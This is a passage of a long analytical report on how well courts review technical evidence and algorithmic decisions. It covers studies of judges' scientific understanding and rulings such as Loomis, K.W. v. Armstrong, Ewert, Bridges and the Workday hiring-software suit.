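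The courts may not explain all the success of the immigrants Walker studied, because the median wait for a new decision was 579 days and some people may have qualified for another form of relief in the meantime. Bondy and colleagues relied on lawyers' reports about their own clients, which probably makes the benefits look larger than they were. But when they compared some of these reports with public sources, they found that lawyers sometimes overlooked benefits.

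None of these results shows how often a ruling changed an agency's practice in other cases, which matters more for setting standards. Walker offers some evidence from earlier interviews with senior officials at a dozen federal appeal bodies, such as those for veterans' benefits and patents. Officials at most of these bodies said they paid close attention to cases that courts sent back, and some said their agencies used the rulings in guidance and training. These are self-reports, and nobody measured whether the training changed later decisions.

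### Did the courts slow rulemaking down?

Dickinson's objection about ossification goes back to an argument that became prominent in the early 1990s. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that courts, Congress and the White House had made rulemaking so demanding that agencies avoided it. He said agencies built enormous records to protect themselves, left old rules alone and issued informal guidance instead of new rules. His evidence came mainly from individual rules. The best-known example from that period is the EPA's asbestos ban, which an appeals court largely struck down in 1991 after the agency had spent ten years preparing it.

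*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) gives the most detailed account of one agency's retreat from writing standards. Congress created the federal car-safety agency in the 1960s mainly to write standards to make every new car safer. By the mid-1970s, the agency had largely turned to recalls, ordering manufacturers to fix defects in cars already on the road. Courts had made standards hard to defend, for example by objecting to the crash-test dummy in the passive-restraint rule and later to a rule on truck brakes. They accepted recalls much more readily, because the agency only had to show that a part was failing too often.

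This history is troubling for anyone who wants case law to improve design, because a recall corrects a specific flaw after people have started driving the car, whereas a standard can require a protection that no car yet has. But Mashaw and Harfst studied only one agency, and industry opposition and changing administrations also discouraged it from writing standards. They argue persuasively that courts contributed, but their history can't be used to measure how much.

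Researchers who counted rules found little sign of general paralysis. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, surveyed federal rulemaking and concluded that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly. They later examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990, a period that began well before hard-look review, and found only weak and mixed evidence of ossification. Gersen and Vermeule, who describe ossification as "long on anecdote and short on data," cite a similar study by Stephen Johnson, who found that the EPA took an average of a year and a half to complete a rule between 2001 and 2005. For years, officials and journalists also repeated the false claim that litigants challenged 80 percent of EPA rules, a figure that did not come from any study.

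The two groups disagree largely because they measured different things. McGarity, Mashaw and Harfst looked at ambitious and contested rules, while most of the rules in a large count are routine. An agency that completes 95 routine rules in one year each and five contested rules in eight years each averages 1.35 years per rule. That seems quick, but the five slow rules may matter more to the public than all the others. If fear of litigation then leads the agency to abandon those five, the average falls to one year even though ossification has become worse.

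Averages also don't capture a shift from rules to recalls or guidance, which may be the main effect of court review on the car-safety agency. The counts do show that courts have not stopped ordinary rulemaking. They are much less reassuring about new rules on expensive technology, where companies have the money to sue and the agency must defend uncertain predictions. A federal rule on AI safety testing would probably be such a rule.

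### Counting rulings on experts

The best-known early count of rulings on expert evidence is *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence* (Dixon and Gill, 2001), a study for RAND, a research organization. It examined 399 opinions that federal trial courts issued in civil cases between 1980 and mid-1999, and recorded how judges dealt with each item of challenged evidence. After *Daubert*, judges discussed reliability more often and found more of the challenged evidence unreliable. They also ended more of these cases before trial, mostly in the defendant's favor. The share of evidence they found unreliable fell after about 1997.

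The later fall may have causes other than judges becoming less strict. Lawyers may have stopped hiring weak experts or made them do better work, as one would hope a usable standard would lead them to do. Opposing lawyers may also have started challenging sound experts in the hope of a lucky ruling. Dixon and Gill could not fully separate these explanations. They also had only written opinions, and a judge who admits an expert after a brief oral argument may never write one.

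Cheng and Yoon (2005) avoided that problem in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* by studying what defendants did. A defendant sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If defendants think *Daubert* is stricter, they should move more cases out of states that still use *Frye*, and fewer once a state adopts *Daubert*. Cheng and Yoon compared Connecticut, which adopted a *Daubert*-style test in 1997, with New York, which kept *Frye*, and then extended the analysis to other states. They found no significant effect on how often defendants moved cases to federal court.

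Cheng and Yoon suggested that *Daubert* might have influenced courts mainly by making judges everywhere more alert to poor science. If so, the exact wording of a test matters less than lawyers assume, as Zaring found for agencies. But Cheng and Yoon's evidence is indirect. Defendants move cases for many reasons, including the likely jury and the speed of the court, and a lawyer's choice of court does not show whether judges admitted better evidence.

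Before the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, critics of lax screening of expert testimony most often cited a count by Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers whose members benefit when judges exclude plaintiffs' experts. The group reviewed 1,059 federal trial court opinions on the rule from 2020 and found that 65 percent did not mention the burden of proof. In 57 of the 94 federal districts, judges disagreed about whether to apply it.

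The sponsor had an interest in the findings, but anyone can check whether an opinion mentions the burden of proof. An omission is harder to interpret, because a judge may apply a familiar requirement without stating it. The group also did not establish how many of the experts were unreliable. However, the official note to Rule 702 had explained this burden since 2000, and judges in many districts still disagreed about it twenty years later. Lawyers and engineers cannot rely on even a written rule until courts follow it consistently.

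### The decisions that nobody counts

Most disputes never produce a ruling that a researcher can count. In England and Wales, people lodged 4,062 claims against public bodies in 2014, but the success rate in Counsel's *Reforming JR* comes from 144 final hearings, of which claimants won 52. Some types of case are much less likely than others to reach a judgment. According to Bondy and colleagues, housing and homelessness made up about a quarter of claims in earlier research but only 2 percent of the 502 final judgments they collected, probably because public bodies settle so many of these cases. Counting only judgments would therefore understate how often people challenge housing decisions.

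An American agency can also avoid a ruling by asking the court to return the agency's decision for reconsideration. Revesz (2018) found in *Voluntary Remands* that courts routinely grant these requests without much scrutiny. An agency that discovers a serious error in its model might therefore withdraw the decision before a judge writes about the error.

Losing claims can also change practice. Of the 103 unsuccessful claims in Bondy and colleagues' survey, 41 brought the claimant some tangible benefit. One council defeated a challenge to cuts in its care budget but still abandoned some of the cuts, rewrote its form for assessing their effect on equality and trained the staff who used it. A count of judgments would include the council's win but not these changes.

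These counts also don't measure whether a ruling was technically right. A table of outcomes would list the MDI case as a loss for the EPA and the boiler case as a win, but it would not show that one equation in the boiler case rested on only 14 boilers, or whether more data would have changed the emission limit. To measure accuracy, researchers would need specialists to reassess the science in a random sample of cases without knowing who had won. The rate at which appeals courts overturn trial judges is a poor substitute, because appeals judges are usually generalists too and may make the same mistake.

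## Tests of whether judges can assess technical methods

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing judges directly. They may ask judges to explain a scientific idea. Or they may give judges a description of a study, include a flaw in some versions, and see whether the flaw changes the judges' decisions.

In the best-known survey, *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) questioned 400 American state judges about the *Daubert* factors. They drew a nationally representative random sample, and 71 percent of the judges they approached took part. Only 5 percent of respondents clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong, and only 4 percent clearly understood error rates. Yet 91 percent thought that judges should screen expert evidence, and 52 percent felt their education had prepared them to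 do it, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*.

The survey is 25 years old, and it measured how well judges could explain an idea without preparation. Many who failed could probably have followed an expert's explanation. Gatowski and colleagues also found that judges gave more weight to general acceptance than to the other factors. This result is more worrying for case law, because a series of rulings based on that factor would mostly require engineers to do whatever their industry already does.

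### Sound studies and flawed ones

The psychologists Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff ran the leading experiment, *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000). Florida judges read about a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about her own research. She had studied how sexually suggestive material affects the way men treat women at work. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read a version with one of three flaws:

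- There was no control group, so nobody could compare the men with others who had not seen the material.
- There was a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups that could explain the result.
- The people running the study knew which result to expect and might have influenced it.

Kovera and McAuliff also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study. Neither publication nor the study's quality affected the judges' decisions. About 17 percent would have admitted the testimony whether the study was sound or flawed, and judges rarely mentioned the flaw when they explained their decisions.

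These judges did not distinguish good research from bad. They were not gullible, since about five in six would have excluded even the sound study. In an AI case, a judge like this would exclude strong evidence against a developer as well as weak evidence.

In a 2019 experiment, Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera gave 111 judges a summary of a case in which a psychologist had tested someone's intelligence. The test was either reliable or unreliable, and in one version the psychologist expected a particular result. According to Palo Alto University, the judges again did not distinguish between the versions, but this time they admitted the evidence at high rates in all of them. The judges may have given more weight to the familiarity of intelligence tests than to the quality of this one.

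The 2019 result is weaker than it looks. If about 37 judges read each version, the standard error of the difference in admission rates between the two groups could be as high as 12 percentage points, so the experiment would usually miss a real difference of 15 points. Kovera worked on both studies, and both concerned psychological evidence. Judges might do better with software whose failures are easy to see, or worse if they find the mathematics intimidating.

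### What training changes

In the 2000 experiment, judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than other judges did, and the study with a confound lower. Training made no difference to how judges rated a study with no control group or one with possible experimenter bias. But the training was not randomly assigned, and judges who chose to study science may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

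There is better evidence that a course can change rulings. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studied an intensive economics program that almost half of federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. The program admitted judges in the order they applied, and judges of all political backgrounds wanted to attend, so self-selection is less of a concern when comparing the same judge's rulings before and after the course. After attending, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. An earlier version of the paper also found that they favored laxer antitrust enforcement.

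These findings don't show that the rulings became more accurate. Judges may have ruled against agencies because they had learned to spot bad cost estimates, or because their teachers were skeptical of regulation. The harsher sentences suggest that judges absorbed some views on policy along with the technique. A course on AI could also influence their views on policy, so it would matter a good deal whether developers, plaintiffs' lawyers or independent scientists designed it.

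### The judges' manual on AI

Federal judges also have a standard reference book. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, publishes it with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The latest version, *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), added chapters on computer science and AI.

In the AI chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), two law professors set out to help judges ask good questions without turning them into programmers. Among other things, they want judges to ask:

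- Is the system doing the job its developers designed it for?
- What are its false positive and false negative rates, and how do those rates relate to this case?
- How has someone validated it, and has anyone kept checking its accuracy?
- Does it perform as well in ordinary use as it did in the laboratory?

A judge with no technical background can ask all of these questions but may still misunderstand the answers. Baker and Hobart report that the FBI's face recognition system has a match rate of 86 percent when it returns at least 50 candidates. This means that if the right person is in the database, that person appears somewhere on the list 86 percent of the time. A judge might instead think that a particular match is 86 percent likely to be right, even though at least 49 of the 50 candidates must be wrong. Baker and Hobart also call the 86 percent a "confidence threshold," which normally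 means the score above which a system reports a match, and a court needs to distinguish this from the match rate.

Their best example of expert scrutiny concerns Stanford software that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays. Outside researchers noticed that it gave higher scores to images from portable machines. Hospitals use these machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the software had partly learned to recognize who was already in the hospital. This is a confound, a type of flaw that scientifically trained judges handled better in the Florida experiment, but a judge would have had little chance of finding it without help from someone who had examined the images.

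Baker and Hobart doubt that case law can be as useful for assessing AI as it was for DNA testing. They warn that precedent may have "limited or diminishing value" because a tool's accuracy can change over time, and they expect courts to examine each application separately. If they are right, judges could spend years on AI evidence without producing a reusable standard.

Baker and Hobart's argument applies mainly to rulings that a particular tool is accurate. A ruling on how to test a tool, like the one that laboratories must validate DNA software themselves, can still apply after the tool is updated. Baker and Hobart also acknowledge that many AI models do not keep learning once people start using them. If the developer keeps the version that was in use when the harm occurred, an expert can test it.

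Nobody appears to have tested whether judges make better decisions after reading the chapter. A researcher could repeat the Florida experiment with a flawed AI validation study, giving the chapter to half the judges.

### Recent studies of judges, jurors and AI

Newer surveys have mostly covered how judges use AI, but using a chatbot teaches a judge little about how to validate one. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges. A majority of the 112 who replied used AI in their work at least occasionally, though few used it daily. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that one judge let clerks use it only for legal research, and another allowed it for birthday poems but not for cases. Because only 22 percent of the sample replied, the results may overrepresent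 judges who find AI interesting.

The Federal Judicial Center's 2026 survey on deepfakes is more direct evidence of how judges treat a technical claim. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (2026), a party's claim that a recording is fake would fail in most federal courtrooms without supporting evidence. Appeals judges responded similarly when the power company criticized the EPA's boiler equations without offering data. Requiring evidence is a sensible way to deal with vague objections, but the party that has to find the evidence may have the least access to it.

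*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (2025) reports two experiments on whether people defer to AI. In one, 1,735 participants chose between prison and a suspended sentence for a defendant who had killed her husband, after receiving conflicting advice from an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law. Some participants learned that the husband had regularly beaten her, and this affected the sentences they chose. A later reanalysis, *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, found that it made no significant difference which adviser recommended which sentence.

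This is weak evidence that people do not trust machines blindly. But the participants chose a sentence, which is largely a moral decision, and the description of the AI included its training on case law but no error rate. The experiment therefore could not show whether jurors would trust a well-tested system more than a badly tested one.

### Leaving the science to experts

Many lawyers would reply that a judge doesn't need to master the science, because each side can hire an expert and challenge the other side's expert. The Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Daubert*, where it named cross-examination and contrary evidence as protections against weak expert testimony.

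Kovera reviews three decades of research on these protections in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Lawyers who read the materials from the Florida experiment were no better than the judges at spotting flaws, and 95 percent said they would try to exclude the testimony whatever the quality of the study, so a judge could learn little about the study from the fact that a lawyer challenged it. Cross-examination helped mock jurors notice a missing control group but not an unreliable test. An opposing expert usually made jurors doubt both experts, whichever one had the better evidence. The exception was an expert who used a visual demonstration to explain the flaws one by one.

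Admitting weak evidence may even make it more persuasive. In *The Gatekeeper Effect*, people were less critical of expert evidence when it was presented in a trial than when they read it elsewhere. Telling them that a judge had reviewed the evidence made no difference, perhaps because they already assumed one had.

Experts do not always supply the information that a court needs, either. Martire and van Golde (2026), in *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, examined the reports and testimony of several experts in one Australian criminal case. The evidence was detailed, but it often lacked information about the experts' ability and the consistency of their opinions. The case shows that detailed expert evidence can leave out how often people who do this kind of analysis are wrong, but one case cannot show how common this omission is.

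### Neutral experts and specialist courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge who cannot choose between two paid experts appoint a third, whom the parties may question. But in a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one in five of the federal trial judges who replied had ever appointed an expert, and about half of those had done so only once. Most judges thought appointments were for exceptional cases and preferred to leave the evidence to the parties. They also had trouble recognizing early enough that they needed an expert, finding someone neutral and arranging payment.

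In 1996 the judge coordinating thousands of federal claims over silicone breast implants appointed four neutral scientists to assess whether the implants caused diseases such as lupus. They reported two years later that the evidence did not support a link, and a committee of the Institute of Medicine reached much the same conclusion in 1999. This is good evidence that neutral experts can help a court reach a sound answer. But the appointment made sense because thousands of people had used similar products and the question stayed the same while the panel worked, whereas a chatbot's model could easily be replaced before a two-year study of it was finished.

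Cecil and Willging found that cases almost always ended in line with the court-appointed expert's view. This is good when the expert is right, but it means that choosing the expert can come close to choosing the winner. A judge can also use a technical adviser, who explains the technology without testifying, but the parties may never hear the advice. The judge can reduce this problem by having the adviser write a report and letting both sides answer it. The report could also help later courts by showing them the technical reasons for a ruling.

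Specialist courts might let judges build up their own knowledge. The United States has sent nearly all patent appeals to one court, the Federal Circuit, since 1982. Its rulings on patent law bind trial courts nationwide, so a developer would face the same patent rules in every region. It is less clear that judges improve with practice. In a 2008 study, David Schwartz found that the Federal Circuit overturned experienced trial judges' interpretations of patents about as often as those of beginners. Trial judges may have learned little, or the appeals court may have been hard to predict.

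### From questionnaires to real cases

In the experiments, nobody pointed out the flaw to the judges. In real cases someone often does, and judges can act on it. The judge in *People v. Hillary*, for example, did not need to define an error rate to see that the local laboratory had never validated STRmix on its own equipment. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how judges perform when a flaw goes unmentioned than when a competent expert explains it.

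In real cases, however, flaws do go unmentioned. Mathers (2023) cites research by Tess Neal and colleagues on the psychological tests that experts use in court. They found that courts routinely admitted tests with weak scientific support, that lawyers rarely challenged the tests' reliability, and that judges often admitted them even after a challenge. The judges' decisions fit those in the intelligence-test experiment, but the lawyers acted very differently from what lawyers in Kovera's study predicted about themselves. Nearly all of those lawyers said they would challenge the expert, perhaps because they didn't have to pay for a challenge when answering a questionnaire. In a real claim worth $20,000, neither side is likely to pay an expert $50,000 to look for a confound in a model's training data.

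## What courts decided in early cases on algorithmic decisions

Few people can pay an expert to examine software that was used to make a decision against them. In several disputes, however, legal aid lawyers, unions and civil liberties groups have covered the cost, and judges have ruled on systems used to set care budgets, rate teachers, accuse people of fraud or predict crime. Most of these systems are much simpler than current AI models. Some courts ruled only on notice and procedure, some asked for an explanation of the result, and a few asked whether anyone had properly tested the system.

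### Winning on notice

Arkansas courts heard evidence of problems with the state's care formula, but a 2018 state ruling and an earlier federal ruling both rested on inadequate public notice. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that the federal ruling protected more than 7,000 people. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm, which ran to 16 pages, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people whose care hours it had cut. In one case, the formula reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems," according to The Regulatory Review.

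An agency can fix a defective notice without changing the formula. After the 2018 ruling, Arkansas reissued the same method as an emergency rule, and the trial judge held the state in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt ruling in April 2019 because the state had followed the procedure for emergency rules, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The vote was 5–2, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted the dissent as saying that the agency "appears to have circumvented" the earlier order. The justices dismissed the state's other appeal as moot because, by then, the state had properly adopted a new rule and the trial judge had lifted his ban.

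The replacement system soon led to a new lawsuit. It classified 30 percent of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, and many lost care before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the claimants' lawyers. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a federal appeals court held that people in the program had a clearly established right to specific notice of a cut, so the claimants could sue the officials personally, as Midpage summarizes. The state settled for $460,000 and promised to change its process, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). Over about seven years of litigation, no court decided whether either system measured people's needs accurately.

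Michigan's fraud software, MiDAS, had a more obvious technical error. The state's unemployment agency began using it in October 2013, and it often spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. If someone earned $5,200 in the first six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, this averaged to $400 a week, and the worker appeared to have hidden $400 in every week of unemployment. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking, and treated silence as an admission. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 fully automated fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong.

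Two lawsuits over MiDAS led to important rulings, but neither court had to decide whether averaging was an acceptable way to look for fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claims against agency officials proceed because people already had a clear right to notice and a hearing before the state took their money. The judges were assessing the complaint, so they assumed its allegations were true. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 on whether the claimants had sued in time. In 2022 it held 4–3 that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. An engineer could learn from these rulings that software must not skip the hearing, but not how it should match wages to weeks.

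### Scores that nobody could check

From about 2011, Houston's school district rated teachers using a commercial model from the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in students' test scores with the average growth across Texas, and the district could dismiss teachers partly because of their ratings. SAS treated the equations and source code as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce a score. The teachers' union sued in 2014.

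In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge let one of the union's claims go to trial. Teachers with a right to keep their jobs are entitled to a fair chance to contest a dismissal, and the judge saw no way for them to do that if they could not check the algorithmic scores used to rate them. The district argued that the Constitution does not require teachers to be able to replicate a score down to the last decimal point. But the district calculated scores to two decimal places, and the judge noted that an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating from positive to negative.

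The district also admitted that it could not correct one teacher's score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. Fuller thought courts handle this kind of problem badly, where changing one result affects others. The judge did not try to decide what the right scores were. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

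The union did worse when it attacked the model's accuracy directly. The judge rejected that claim because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and a legitimate goal, and even a crude measure can meet that test. In 2015, a federal appeals court had applied the same test to uphold a Florida policy that rated some teachers on students or subjects they did not teach. In a settlement of the Houston case, the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable, and it paid $237,000 toward the union's legal fees.

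### The written warning in *Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge considered a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that the state had been introducing since about 2012. The report rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. The tool's developer would not disclose how it weighted defendants' answers, and Loomis argued that this kept him from challenging the score's accuracy.

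The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), for several reasons. Loomis had the questionnaire answers behind his score, which came mostly from his criminal record and his own statements, and could correct any that were wrong. Other states, including New York, had tested COMPAS and found it reasonably accurate. The trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and said he would have imposed it without the score. The court also limited future use of the tool. Judges may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning that:

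- the developer has refused to disclose how it weights factors or calculates scores
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study on people in Wisconsin
- some studies raise the question of whether it wrongly rates more minority defendants as high-risk
- its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as the population changes
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

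Critics argue that the warning does little to protect a defendant. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) pointed out that the warning gives judges no guidance on how much to discount a score. A judge who learns that a scale has not been tested locally still doesn't know whether it reads too high or too low. Checking the answers would not help Loomis if the tool gave too much weight to one of them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. Neither side's lawyers could explain the tool well, and her colleagues had refused a brief from the developer.

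The Wisconsin Supreme Court's strongest reason for allowing the COMPAS score was that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Wisconsin judges sentenced people on their own impressions long before COMPAS existed, and nobody can inspect how a judge weighs those impressions either. But there is little point in including a score that never affects the sentence, and if it does affect the sentence, the defendant has a strong interest in knowing whether it is accurate. The justices could also have required a Wisconsin validation study by a certain date, since they themselves warned that none had been completed. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

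### What European courts asked companies and governments to explain

In 2020, a Dutch court counted secrecy against the government, whereas in Wisconsin the lack of information had hurt the defendant's case. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data from several agencies to identify people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud, under a law that took effect in 2014. The state refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators it used. The District Court of The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked or check it for discrimination. The government did not appeal.

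The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled twice on credit scores under the EU's data protection law. That law generally bars companies from making important decisions about people by automated means alone, but it allows exceptions with safeguards. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after a German agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A developer therefore cannot always escape responsibility by leaving the final decision to a customer.

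In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU court held that the customer was entitled to know how the credit agency had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

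Engineers can act on this ruling by changing one input at a time and reporting, for example, that the customer would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. But such an explanation can be clear even if the score poorly predicts who will pay. The customer would learn that her short time at the address counted against her, but not whether it should have counted.

### A judge examines the data in Idaho

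Of the early cases, *K.W. v. Armstrong* comes closest to a court reviewing an algorithm's design. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho relied on Medicaid to pay for their care at home. The state set each person's annual budget with a formula that started from a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each of the person's characteristics. For one woman, the formula started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. When budgets fell in 2011, the state called its reasons "trade secrets," according to the ACLU of Idaho. The ACLU sued in January 2012 and obtained the formula.

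The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes damaging evidence about how the state built the formula. Officials began with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had ID numbers that matched nobody or lacked important information, and one gave a person a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records. Judge Lynn Winmill wrote that 66 percent of the original records had gone unused. The correct figure is 79 percent, but the error did not affect his reasoning.

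The state's analyst replied that the remaining sample of 733 records was still statistically significant. But one region had changed how it kept its data and was substantially underrepresented. A larger sample with the same gap would have had the same bias, whereas 733 records drawn at random might have been enough for a rough formula. Winmill relied instead on the number of known errors, which suggested that there were others nobody had found.

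Winmill also looked at the formula's results. The state's own staff estimated that it gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of participants, or 360 to 540 people. The state answered that the average participant did not use the full budget, and Winmill replied that an adequate average does not help the people whose budgets are too small. Earlier, when staff still reviewed the formula's figures by hand, they raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. Officials knew they should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so, and they had never checked how many budgets were too low. This was partly because the state's lawyers had advised them to stop testing the formula during the lawsuit.

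Winmill held in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. Each side had an expert with a detailed proposal for repairing it, but Winmill left the repair to the parties, telling them to agree on a better formula and a plan for regular testing. He added that he did not require perfection. Fuller's argument supports roughly this division of labor, in which a court requires testing and leaves the weights to someone else.

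Idaho struggled to replace its formula. In a settlement that Winmill approved in January 2017, the state promised a new one, with a target of two years. It chose a commercial assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the user's manual. A magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic," according to the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to choose another assessment. In March 2025, Winmill found the state in contempt over the delays. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" meant to reform state agencies.

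By January 2026, almost ten years after the ruling, the state was back at "square one," according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The court that examined a formula most closely has not obtained a tested replacement. The claimants still gained a good deal. A 2014 injunction restored over $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*, and the settlement lets participants keep their earlier budgets if those are higher.

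### A duty to test

The main question in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) was who has to find out whether a tool works. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. High scores could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole. Psychologists had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. As with the benefit claimants who had cerebral palsy, a good overall accuracy rate could hide errors for the smaller group, in this case Indigenous prisoners. The prison service had known of concerns about this since 2000 but had not resolved them.

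Ewert won at trial but lost on appeal because he had not proved that the tools gave false results for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he did not need to prove this. A statute required the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners was accurate, and seven of the nine judges found that the service had breached this duty by continuing to use the tools without checking them. The court said the service must at least research whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and change or stop using them if necessary. It rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and didn't specify how large the studies should be or how much difference was acceptable.

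This reasoning could help many people harmed by AI systems. Ewert could not have run a validation study from prison, but the prison service had the records to do one. The court placed the duty to test on the organization that held the data, which keeps a challenger from losing for lack of evidence that only the other side can collect.

Two years later, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales reached a similar result in *R (Bridges) v. Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). From 2017, the police had scanned crowds with face recognition software and compared each face with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued. The court held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force had breached its duty to consider equality, because it had never tried to find out whether the software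 made more mistakes for women or for people of some races.

The police force had reviewed its own alerts and seen no sign of bias, but the court considered that analysis incomplete. The system immediately deleted data on people it did not match, so nobody knew how many women or members of minorities it had scanned. If it had scanned 10,000 men and 5,000 women and produced 20 false alerts for each group, the error rate for women would have been twice as high. The vendor said it had trained the software on a varied set of faces but would not share the details, for commercial reasons. The court accepted that the refusal might be understandable, but held that the police could not leave their own legal duty to a supplier.

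South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police then had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test the software. Its 2023 report found no statistically significant difference between races or sexes when operators set the match threshold at 0.6 or higher, but at lower settings the software produced more false matches for Black people. Of the rulings here, this one led most clearly to a number that an engineer could use, although scientists supplied that number, as they did with DNA software.

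### Workday's screening software

Private employers make far more automated decisions than prisons or police forces, but the leading case on hiring software has not reached a ruling on whether the software discriminated. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells the software, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He said employers using it had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent when it screened applicants.

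In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. She said the critical issue was whether the system had a disparate impact on them, meaning that it disadvantaged them, intentionally or not, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring such claims, and two federal appeals courts have agreed, as HR Dive reports. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The same software could therefore create liability in California but not in Illinois or Florida. In June, she had also allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools there, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal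 Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to stop the case from proceeding as a group lawsuit. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by then, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions, much as the German credit agency said of the bank. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear arguments on March 9, 2027.

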